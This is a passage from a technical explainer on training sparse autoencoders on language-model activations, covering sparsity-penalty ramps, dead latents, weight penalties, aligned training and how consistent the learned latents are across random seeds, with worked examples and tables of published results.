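| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The column (−0.6, 0.8) shows why a gradual increase can help. With λ = 1.2 from the start, training pushes the latent's activation to zero, and its column then stops updating. With λ = 0, the latent stays active at 0.56 and leaves an error of (1.536, 1.152). Training turns the column towards that error, and so towards x. Once the column reaches (0.6, 0.8), the latent can stay active at λ = 1.2, with an activation of 1.40.

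Raising the sparsity penalty gradually does not help the latent with decoder column (0.8, −0.6), because the reconstruction loss alone pushes its activation down. Tied initialisation deals with this case, since a latent whose encoder row also points along (0.8, −0.6) would not fire on x.

Adam's updates depend little on the scale of the gradient, so a weak penalty acting alone would lower an encoder bias almost as fast as a strong one. Starting with a small λ helps because reconstruction then outweighs the penalty on more tokens, which changes the direction the weights move.

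At full strength, Anthropic's default penalty would be severe for untrained latents. The April 2024 recipe scales activation vectors to an average length of √d, so w·x for a random unit-length direction has a standard deviation of about 1 at any d. With λ = 5, a latent needs w·r₀ above 2.5 to stay active. If its encoder and decoder directions match and the other latents reconstruct nothing yet, only about 1% of the tokens on which it fires meet that condition, compared with about 62% at λ = 1.

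A bug in Anthropic's code provided indirect evidence that the first training steps matter. The code for ghost grads, the early method for reviving dead latents, mistakenly treated every latent as dead at the start of training and so gave all of them an extra gradient. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. However, ghost grads helped mainly on one-layer models and made little difference in initial tests on larger ones.

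### How long the increase lasts

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe raises the sparsity penalty over the first 5% of training, which is 10,000 steps in a default run of 200,000. Lieberum and colleagues also used 10,000 steps for Gemma Scope, but their runs lasted between 1 and 4 million steps. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the penalty over the first 2,000 steps when they trained JumpReLU SAEs on the Qwen3 language models for *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises the penalty throughout training, as Anthropic's January 2025 recipe does.

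| Recipe | Length of ramp | Share of run | Activation vectors during the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 10,000 steps | 5% | 41 million with batches of 4,096 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 10,000 steps | 0.3–1% | 41 million |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | Whole run | 100% | All |
| *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* | Whole run, about 6,100 steps | 100% | 100 million |
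| He and colleagues, Qwen3 | 2,000 steps | 0.5–0.8% | 41 million |

The three short ramps cover the same amount of data. The Qwen3 suite follows Gemma Scope's methods, so it may have taken that amount from Gemma Scope, with fewer steps to match its larger batches of 20,480.

The sum of the learning rates over the ramp is probably a better measure of its length than the amount of data, because the size of Adam's steps hardly depends on the batch size. This sum is the furthest that a weight can move during the ramp. It is about 0.5 for Anthropic's April 2024 defaults, 0.7 for Gemma Scope and 0.3 for the Qwen3 suite. Each is many times the size of a typical entry in a unit-length column, so even the shortest ramp is long enough for a column to turn completely if its gradients are consistent.

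If a short ramp is enough for that, the whole-run ramp needs another justification. Anthropic gives none, but its new sparsity penalty suggests one.

### The January 2025 loss

The January 2025 recipe trains JumpReLU SAEs. With z_i for a latent's raw value and θ_i for its threshold, the loss has three parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ tanh(4 f_i‖w_i‖) + λ_P Σ ReLU(θ_i − z_i)‖w_i‖

The first part of the loss is the squared error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose coefficient λ rises from zero throughout training. Anthropic gives values of around 10 for λ in one place and a default of 20 in another. The third part, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, has a fixed coefficient of λ_P = 3 × 10⁻⁶.

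In February 2024, Anthropic reported that a tanh penalty gave ReLU SAEs a better trade-off between L0 and the share of the language model's loss recovered, often by a wide margin. But the latents were much harder to interpret, and the most frequent ones fired on more than 10% of the data. The team could not fix this and put the idea aside. Anthropic brought tanh back in the January 2025 recipe but did not say whether JumpReLU solved the problem.

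The tanh penalty pushes down weak latents more than strong ones. Its slope measures how strongly it pushes down a latent's contribution f‖w‖. An L1 penalty with λ = 5 has a slope of 5 whatever the size of the contribution.

| Contribution f‖w‖ | Slope of tanh penalty, λ = 20 | Slope of tanh penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 80 | 4 |
| 0.52 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.005 |

At full strength, the tanh penalty pushes a barely active latent down 16 times as hard as the L1 penalty. A ramp over the whole run keeps the maximum slope below 5 for the first 6% of training. By then, many latents may have grown strong enough that most of this push no longer applies to them. This is a plausible reason for a longer ramp, but a slow start followed by a faster increase might work as well.

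### Reviving silent latents with the pre-act loss

The pre-act loss gives inactive latents a gradient, so that the SAE can recover those that the sparsity penalty has pushed below their thresholds. The published formula has f_i where the one above has z_i. This is probably a mistake, because Anthropic describes the term as acting whenever a latent is inactive, but f_i is zero for every inactive latent and would give its encoder no gradient.

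The coefficient can be tiny because the term acts on so many tokens. For a latent with a column of length 1, each inactive token pushes the raw value up with a gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the latent fires once in 10,000 tokens, these pushes add up to 0.03 between firings, which is small compared with the ordinary gradient from a firing. If it fires once in 10 million tokens, they add up to 30 and are likely to dominate. The term therefore mainly affects nearly dead latents, and they don't have to be labelled as dead first.

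This term provides the only gradient for a latent that never fires, and Adam strengthens the effect by scaling even a gradient of 10⁻⁶ up to nearly a full step, provided ε has its usual value and clipping does not shrink the gradient much further. At the default learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, that latent's encoder bias rises by 2 in about 10,000 steps.

If the code lets gradients flow through the factor ‖w_i‖, the term also shortens the columns of silent latents, again at nearly the full learning rate. With d = 512, an average entry of a new column is about 0.022 and would reach zero in about 110 steps. Treating ‖w_i‖ as a constant in this term would avoid the problem, though Anthropic does not specify this.

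The recipe is also weak evidence for using a long ramp, because the pre-act loss could have kept latents alive with a short ramp too.

### When the ramp meets the learning-rate decay

The January 2025 recipe decays the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of training, so the sparsity coefficient reaches its final value exactly when the learning rate reaches zero. The last column below gives the share of the run's total learning still remaining, where total learning is the sum of the learning rates of all steps.

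| Progress through training | λ | Learning rate | Learning still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 44% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 95% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The SAE never trains at its final λ. The average λ over the run, weighted by the learning rate, is only 45% of the final value, compared with 97% under the April 2024 schedule. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to zero, so the weighted average is even lower, at about 30%. At 90% of training, the learning rate is already about 3% of its peak.

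This makes the final L0 harder to predict. Halfway through a run, the penalty is only half its final value, so L0 will usually be higher than at the end. Stopping the run early doesn't give a finished SAE with a weaker penalty, because the learning rate has not yet decayed. The total loss can also rise while the SAE is improving, because λ is rising, so it is better to track the squared error and L0 separately.

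The final L0 may also stay above the value that training to convergence at the final λ would give, though the gap is probably modest in a long training run. A clearly active latent adds about λ to the loss and reduces the squared error by at most (w·r₀)², so using it can lower the total loss only when w·r₀ exceeds √λ. This cutoff is 4.24 at 90% of training and 4.47 at the end, where λ = 20, so the last tenth of the ramp raises it by only 5%.

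Run length also matters, because a short pilot run may end with a different L0 from a long run with the same λ. At the default learning rate, each weight can move by up to 1.0 during the last 10% of a 200,000-step run, but by at most 0.1 during the last 10% of a 20,000-step run, so the weights in the shorter run have less opportunity to adjust to the last increase in λ. Anyone aiming for a particular L0 should tune λ with the intended schedule and, if possible, the intended number of steps.

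He and colleagues avoid much of this tuning by setting a target L0 of 80 or 160 and fixing the final λ at 1.0. Their ramp is also short, so more than 99% of the run uses the full penalty. But their published loss has no term for the target, so it is unclear how they use the target in training.

### Evidence for a gradual increase

Nobody appears to have published an SAE experiment that changes only the length of the ramp. Successful recipes have low death rates, which is consistent with the ramp helping, but each recipe combines it with other measures. OpenAI's GPT-4 baselines come closer to a test. They had few dead latents with a 5% ramp instead of resampling, but Gao and colleagues adopted the norm-weighted penalty at the same time.

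The most direct test of a delayed penalty is in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), which used an L1 penalty to make the neurons of language models sparse, rather than to train sparse autoencoders. Dead neurons appeared very early in training, which suggested delaying the penalty. The modified schedule had no L1 penalty for 5,000 steps and then raised it linearly over another 5,000. With this schedule, however, the number of nonzero activations increased considerably throughout training, which defeated much of the penalty's purpose.

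This result may not carry over to SAEs. A language model's neurons keep changing the representations that later layers use, whereas an SAE trains on activations from a frozen model. A researcher can also raise λ if a delayed penalty leaves the SAE too dense. The result does show that delaying a penalty can change both the final sparsity and the number of dead units. To compare ramps fairly, a researcher should therefore adjust λ so that every SAE ends at the same L0, then compare squared error and dead latents.

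### The feature-starvation argument

If latents inevitably die once the L1 penalty reaches its final strength, raising the penalty gradually only delays this. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue for such a cause in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They attribute dead latents, which they also call "feature starvation", to the combination of an L1 penalty, overlapping dictionary directions and a simple encoder.

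A dictionary with two nearly parallel columns, (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), illustrates the argument. With a very small penalty, the best code for x = (2, 0) is about 2 on the first latent and 0 on the second. For x = (1.995, 0.1), it is about 1 on each. The input moves by only 0.1, but both activations change by 1. An encoder can reproduce this only with rows of length about 10, such as (0, 10) for the second latent. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent keeps encoder weights too small for such sharp changes, so training pushes the unstable latents below zero instead of fitting them.

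Their proofs show that adding a squared penalty on the activations makes the ideal code more stable, but not that instability kills latents during training. In principle, Adam can also produce long encoder rows. At the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ that the team used on Llama 3.1 8B, a weight could reach 10 in 20,000 of the run's 100,000 steps.

Their experiments give little support to the idea that L1 is the main cause. On synthetic data whose true directions did not overlap, SAEs with L1-type penalties had hardly any dead latents. When the directions overlapped strongly, the largest losses of latents they report were in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. The table compares these with the team's own design, the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE), which combines the squared penalty with an L1 penalty whose strength varies between latents.

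| Data | Approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, strong overlap | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% |
| Pythia 70M | 16–18 | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia 70M | 32–34 | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32–35 | 88.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 126–128 | 80.3% | 39.3% |

The AEN-SAE usually kept more latents alive, even though it had an L1 penalty from the first step. But it reconstructed the language models' activations less well, explaining 47% of the variance in the last row, compared with 66% for TopK.

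The TopK baseline was weak because Chaudhry and colleagues used neither an auxiliary loss nor tied initialisation. OpenAI's SAEs lost a similar share of their latents without these techniques, so their absence can explain the loss of 80–88% of latents on Llama. The team also acknowledges that some latents may be inactive because training was too short for rare concepts. The Llama SAEs had 131,072 latents and were trained on about 400 million tokens.

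Chaudhry and colleagues describe strong shrinkage and sensitivity to λ in plain L1 SAEs, but their tables omit the share of dead latents. They do not mention ramping λ for these SAEs, so the experiments cannot show whether a ramp would have helped.

In their own method, the AEN-SAE, the formula for the L1 weights gives rarely active latents up to ten times the basic penalty, although one passage in the paper describes the opposite. A latent that starts badly would therefore face a growing penalty before it could recover. To prevent this, the team kept the weights equal for the first 4,000 steps on Pythia 70M and then phased in the differences over 2,000 more. Raising λ gradually rests on the same assumption, that a latent that dies early could have become useful with more time.

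In the toy SAE, both views can be right about different latents. The latent that starts with the column (−0.6, 0.8) only needs time to turn towards x, so a ramp can save it permanently. But if a latent's concept never gives w·r₀ more than 0.56, even with the ideal column, its best activation at λ = 1.2 is zero. A ramp only delays that latent's death, and keeping it alive requires a lower final λ or a different penalty.

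### What TopK SAEs use instead

TopK SAEs have no λ to raise, and a fixed k imposes full sparsity from the first step. Gao and colleagues rely on tied initialisation and AuxK instead. The closest equivalent of a ramp would be to start with a large k and lower it gradually.

Some TopK designs still have penalties that need a ramp. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes SAEs that keep the top 32 latents, each of which can have its own group of more specific latents. Training adds a small L1 penalty and a penalty that pushes directions apart. Both rise from zero over the first 1,000 steps, as the learning rate warms up. Fewer than 1% of the latents were dead by a strict test of 1 million tokens, but the paper attributes this to the penalty on directions, not the ramp.

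Latents can become inactive even without an L1 penalty. In *SynthSAEBench*, latents that almost never fired were even more common in Matryoshka SAEs than in BatchTopK SAEs at low L0, despite an auxiliary loss. The paper suggests that these SAEs settle into poor local minima. An auxiliary loss adapted to the nested dictionaries reduced the problem.

At moderate widths, there may be few dead latents for the auxiliary loss to revive. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* trained eight SAEs with 16,384 latents each and switched the auxiliary loss on only when at least one of the eight had a dead latent. The loss was off at all but the last two recorded checkpoints, and no SAE had more than three dead latents at any checkpoint.

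## Whether runs agree across random seeds: two experiments from 2026

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed that sets the starting weights. On an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. On an MLP in Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

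### Matching one dictionary to another

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 7 in one run may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose pair latents across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. This similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They compute one pairing from the encoder rows and another from the decoder columns. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

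A simpler measure takes each latent's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if two latents have the same neighbour. The two measures can disagree. Suppose SAE A and SAE B have two latents each, with these similarities:

| | Latent B1 | Latent B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Latent A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Both latents of A have B1 as their nearest neighbour, so the average similarity is 0.925 and both pass the threshold of 0.7. The best one-to-one pairing matches A1 to B2 and A2 to B1, which gives an average of 0.75 and only one latent above the threshold. The two measures gave nearly the same answer in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, but a dictionary with many near-duplicates would look more reproducible under the nearest-neighbour measure.

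Paulo and Belrose also found that runs overlapped less in wider SAEs and in TopK SAEs with a larger k, and more after longer training. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same effects of k and training length in TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M. They call a latent stable if its decoder column has a similarity of at least 0.7 with some column in each of two other runs. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. Dead latents explain only part of the drop at k = 256, because only 16% of the live latents were stable.

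All of these SAEs started with tied encoders and kept their decoder columns at unit length, so the two settings do not guarantee agreement.

### Tied starts and unit-length columns on MNIST

Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook tested the two settings in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They first trained SAEs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. They used three seeds, and each SAE had 1,568 latents and an L1 sparsity penalty. Some SAEs also had a penalty on the weights, either on their absolute values (L1) or on their squares (L2).

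| Encoder start and decoder columns | Weight penalty | Latents with a close match | Shared latents | Shared, among live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, unconstrained | None | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Tied, unit length | None | 48.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Tied, unit length | L1 | 51.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Tied, unit length | L2 | 42.9% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

A latent has a close match if some decoder column in the other SAE has a similarity above 0.7 to its own, ignoring sign. Shared latents must also pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter test on both encoder and decoder.

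In the first two rows, agreement between runs depends heavily on the measure used. With a tied start and unit-length columns, nearly half the latents had a close match, up from 3.6%, but hardly any passed the strict test. Jedryszek and Crook changed both settings together, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the close matches.

Some of those matches may reflect only the average image. Pixel values are never negative, so this average is large, and decoder columns that contain it resemble one another whatever else they encode. For example, the columns (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) share only their first entry, but their cosine similarity is 1/1.25 = 0.8, which is above the threshold. Nobody has checked how much the average contributes to the 48.3%.

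### What an L2 weight penalty does to the encoder

The L2 penalty adds the following term to the loss, where a_i is the encoder row of latent i and w_i its decoder column:

λ_w Σ (‖a_i‖² + ‖w_i‖²)

With unit-length columns, the decoder part of this sum is constant, so the penalty acts on the encoder alone.

This tends to turn each encoder row towards its decoder column. Suppose a latent's encoder row a and decoder column w must satisfy a·w = 1 for the latent to reconstruct its own direction. The shortest row that does so is w/‖w‖², which equals w when the column has length 1. Any part of the row at right angles to the column adds to the penalty. With the column (1, 0), the row (1, −0.75) has a penalty of 1.56λ_w, while the row (1, 0) has a penalty of λ_w. Training favours the longer row only if its extra part, which cancels interference from an overlapping concept, reduces the reconstruction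 error by more than 0.56λ_w.

The same penalty can also eliminate latents that rarely fire. A silent latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction, so only the penalty changes its encoder row. A typical entry of a unit-length row with 512 entries is 0.044, and at λ_w = 10⁻⁴ its penalty gradient is about 9 × 10⁻⁶. This is far above Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸, so Adam scales it up to nearly a full step. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the row would shrink to almost nothing within a few hundred steps. As the row shrinks, the latent becomes less likely to reach the top k again.

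### The weight penalty on a language model

Jedryszek and Crook then trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each of four values of k. All the SAEs had tied initialisation and unit-length columns. Adding the L2 penalty at λ_w = 10⁻⁴ raised the proportion of live latents that passed the strict test from under 2% to about 35%.

However, with the penalty at k = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents remained alive, whereas all of them counted as alive without it. The number of shared latents therefore rose from fewer than about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest.

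Jedryszek and Crook concede that the weight penalty may work mainly by making the dictionary smaller. They suspect that an SAE with about 1,500 latents and no penalty would learn largely the same latents, but they did not train one. Karl Li's *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* supports their suspicion. At a stricter similarity threshold of 0.9, TopK SAEs with 2,048 latents shared 31% of their decoder columns between seeds after training on 101 million activation vectors. Those with 16,384 latents shared only 20% after training on twice as many vectors. The narrower SAEs had no weight penalty, though their k was slightly lower (25 instead of 32).

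The baseline in the Pythia experiment was also unusually weak. Without the weight penalty, the average similarity between a latent and its closest match was at most 0.32. Random directions would score about 0.18 in a dictionary of this size, and Lim and colleagues' SAEs scored 0.79 on the same layer of the same model. Their SAEs had half as many latents and were trained on a billion tokens. In their experiments, the share of stable latents rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion, counting only latents that matched in both of the other runs or in neither. A longer run without the penalty may therefore produce much of the agreement that the penalty produced.

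The Pythia experiment's definition of a live latent could also have lowered the baseline. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as alive if its encoder row and decoder column have a cosine similarity above 0.1. With tied initialisation and no weight penalty, a latent that never fires keeps a similarity of 1, so it would count as alive even though it is still at its random starting point. Such latents were probably uncommon at k = 40, since all 300 latents they sampled from the unpenalised SAE fired in ways that a language model could describe.

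They also tested whether the surviving latents were more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder column to the model's activations to change the text it generates. Steering worked in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But the team excluded 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE because they had no valid description. Counting those as failures would lower the penalised SAE's success rate to 8.0%.

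### Holding the encoder–decoder product at 1

Fixing a·w links a latent's encoder and decoder more directly. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung call this product the alignment score. In trained SAEs of several designs, many latents had a score near 1 and many others a score near 0. In one SAE, latents with higher scores were more likely to have a close match in a second, larger SAE (correlation 0.65).

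Their method holds the score at exactly 1 for every latent throughout training. The training code stores an unconstrained vector p for each latent and moves it along the decoder column until the condition holds:

1. Write the encoder row as a = p + αw, where α is a number still to be found.
2. Require a·w = 1, which gives p·w + α‖w‖² = 1.
3. Solve for α = (1 − p·w)/‖w‖².

The encoder row is therefore

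a = p + ((1 − p·w)/‖w‖²) w

If the column is w = (0.6, 0.8) and the stored vector is p = (1, 0), then p·w = 0.6 and α = 0.4, so the encoder row is (1.24, 0.32). Its product with the column is 0.744 + 0.256 = 1, as required.

The condition is compatible with the scale freedom of an SAE, because multiplying the column by c and dividing the row by c leaves their product unchanged, (a/c)·(cw) = a·w. In the example, doubling the column to (1.2, 1.6) and halving the row to (0.62, 0.16) still gives 1. Since the constraint does not fix the column's length, Brzozowski and Chung handle it with the norm-weighted penalty in their ReLU SAEs.

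By the chain rule, the stored vector p receives only the part of the encoder gradient perpendicular to the decoder column w. Anthropic's 2023 recipe uses a similar projection for the decoder. Moving p along w doesn't change the encoder row, so one number per latent is redundant. Brzozowski and Chung fix the last entry of every p at zero, which gives the SAE slightly fewer parameters than usual.

The constraint is much looser than tied weights, which force a latent's encoder row to equal its decoder column. A latent with the column (1, 0) can still learn the row (1, −0.75) to cancel an overlapping concept, because their dot product is 1. In a comparison at 16,384 latents, tied weights reduced the number of dead latents but worsened reconstruction, while aligned training improved both.

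### Results of aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The main runs used 50 million tokens in batches of 2,048, which is about 24,000 steps.

| Measure | SAEs | Effect of aligned training |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at equal L0 | ReLU, both models, three widths | Better at all four sparsity levels |
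| Dead latents | ReLU, both models, 4,000 latents | From about 20% to almost none |
| Dead latents | TopK and BatchTopK, Gemma, 65,000 latents | Fewer |
| Cross-seed agreement | TopK with k = 20, Gemma, 65,000 latents | Higher throughout training |

In runs of 500 million tokens on Gemma, with 65,000 latents, aligned training also gave better reconstructions and fewer dead latents. The aligned SAEs reconstructed better than both the team's own baseline and published SAEs from the SAEBench suite. On a test of whether latents separate a person's gender from their profession, aligned training was better at every sparsity on Pythia. On Gemma, standard training was slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned training was better above that.

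It is less clear why the constraint prevents dead latents. With a·w = 1, adding s times a latent's decoder column to the input raises the latent's raw value by s, so training cannot stop the latent from activating by turning its encoder row away from that column. A large negative encoder bias can still do so, which means the constraint makes dead latents less likely but does not rule them out.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that linking the encoder and decoder improves agreement between seeds because it leaves the optimiser fewer ways to reach different dictionaries. But on Gemma, the constraint removes only one of the 2,304 directions in which each encoder row can move. If the constraint helps, that direction must matter far more than most.

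The lower number of dead latents could also account for part of the gain in agreement. The measure averages the similarity between each decoder column and its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, including dead latents. A latent that dies early stays close to its random starting column, which on Gemma would have a similarity of only about 0.1 to its nearest neighbour. If live latents have an average similarity of 0.7 and a fifth of the dictionary is dead, the overall average is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Reviving the dead latents so that they match as well as the others would raise it to 0.70 without improving agreement among the latents that were already alive. Reporting agreement for live latents alone would separate the two effects.

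Another possibility is that aligned SAEs simply converge sooner. Lim and colleagues found that agreement in ordinary TopK SAEs is still rising at 50 million tokens, so a lead at that point could shrink in a longer run. The 500-million-token comparison covers reconstruction and dead latents but not agreement.

Brzozowski and Chung tested only two model families, and fixing a·w at 1 may also make the first reconstruction too large in much wider ReLU SAEs. Other recipes can adjust a·w to control that size. With random columns and zero biases, the expected first output is m/(2d) times the input, whatever the length of the columns. That is about 14 times the input for 65,536 latents on Gemma, and it would be over 200 times for a million. TopK SAEs avoid the problem because only k latents contribute.

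### Starting weights and data order

Two runs can differ in their starting weights, in the order of their training data or in both. Paulo and Belrose kept the order fixed, as did Lim and colleagues, who warn that this probably makes the latents easier to match. Agreement between fully independent runs may therefore be lower than these figures.

Li's runs can be used to roughly separate the effects of starting weights and data order. He trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 32 on Pythia-70M, using 200 million activation vectors. Six runs differed in both starting weights and data order. Two more differed from each other only in data order.

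| Runs | Different start | Different data order | Test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | Yes | No | Encoder and decoder, 0.7 | 42% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70M, k = 64 | Yes | No | Decoder, 0.7, in two other runs | 64% |
| Li, Pythia-70M | Yes | Yes | Decoder, 0.9 | 20% |
| Li, Pythia-70M | No | Yes | Decoder, 0.9 | 30% |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, because the others use different SAEs and tests. In those two, data order had a large effect. When runs had the same starting weights but different data order, 70% of the decoder columns had no counterpart at a similarity of 0.9. Changing the starting weights as well raised this to 80%.

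Li's results do not show that data order matters seven times as much as the starting weights. Li had no runs with different starts and the same order, so the effect of the starting weights alone is unknown, and the two effects may not be additive. The figure for a shared start also comes from a single pair of runs. Most importantly, runs with the same start begin in perfect agreement and diverge during training, while runs with different starts begin with almost no agreement and converge. The remaining gap of ten percentage points may partly reflect latents that have not moved far from where they began, and longer training might close it.

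Too little data can prevent almost all agreement between seeds. When Li trained SAEs of the same width for many passes over only 12,288 activation vectors, fewer than one column in 10,000 matched.

Runs can appear to agree perfectly because they share a starting point. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested the archetypal SAE, which builds each decoder column as a weighted average of fixed points in the data. Earlier work had reported that this design made dictionaries more stable, but every run had started from the same set of points and therefore the same decoder. On Pythia 160M, two runs with such a shared start had an average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) of zero between nearest columns throughout training. When the runs started from different random weights, the distance was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached about 0.17,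 so the archetypal design converged more slowly.

Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs with different starts move towards a common solution. Only stabilisation shows that training on the data made the runs more alike. According to Paulo and Belrose, DeepMind initialised every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection from one seed, so latents that match between layers may be similar partly because of the shared initialisation.

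### Why agreement does not make a latent correct

Two runs that start far apart and converge can still share a flaw, because they optimise the same loss. For instance, feature absorption lowers the sparsity penalty in any run, and if it reduces the total loss enough, it will recur under every seed. Nanda's uninterpretable encoder direction also recurred across seeds.

Matching also relies on weight directions, which show what a latent detects and writes but not how the language model uses it. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens and found a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations. They note that this correlation does not establish that the latents play the same causal role, and that testing that would require intervening on the model.

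A latent can be meaningful even if it appears in only one SAE. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent fired. Descriptions of shared latents were more accurate on average, but some latents that appeared in only one SAE also had accurate descriptions. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

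Two runs may also learn different directions for the same region of activation space. For example, if some activations are spread evenly over a plane, one SAE might cover the plane with three decoder columns 120° apart, and another with the same three columns rotated by 60°. Each column is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other SAE, a similarity of 0.5, so no latent counts as shared even though the two dictionaries cover the plane equally well.

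In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found across several models and SAE designs that individual unstable latents did not recur across seeds, but were concentrated in low-dimensional regions that did recur. Individually, these latents had little effect on reconstruction or on the language model's predictions, and many responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

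Li's SAEs gave a similar result. He tried to rebuild each decoder column of one run from the columns of another, to a similarity of 0.9. A single column was enough for 20% of them, while combinations of up to 32 columns, typically about five, were enough for 71%. When he rotated the second dictionary at random, he could rebuild almost none, so having many columns to choose from does not by itself explain the result. Much of the apparent disagreement between seeds is therefore the same structure divided up differently.
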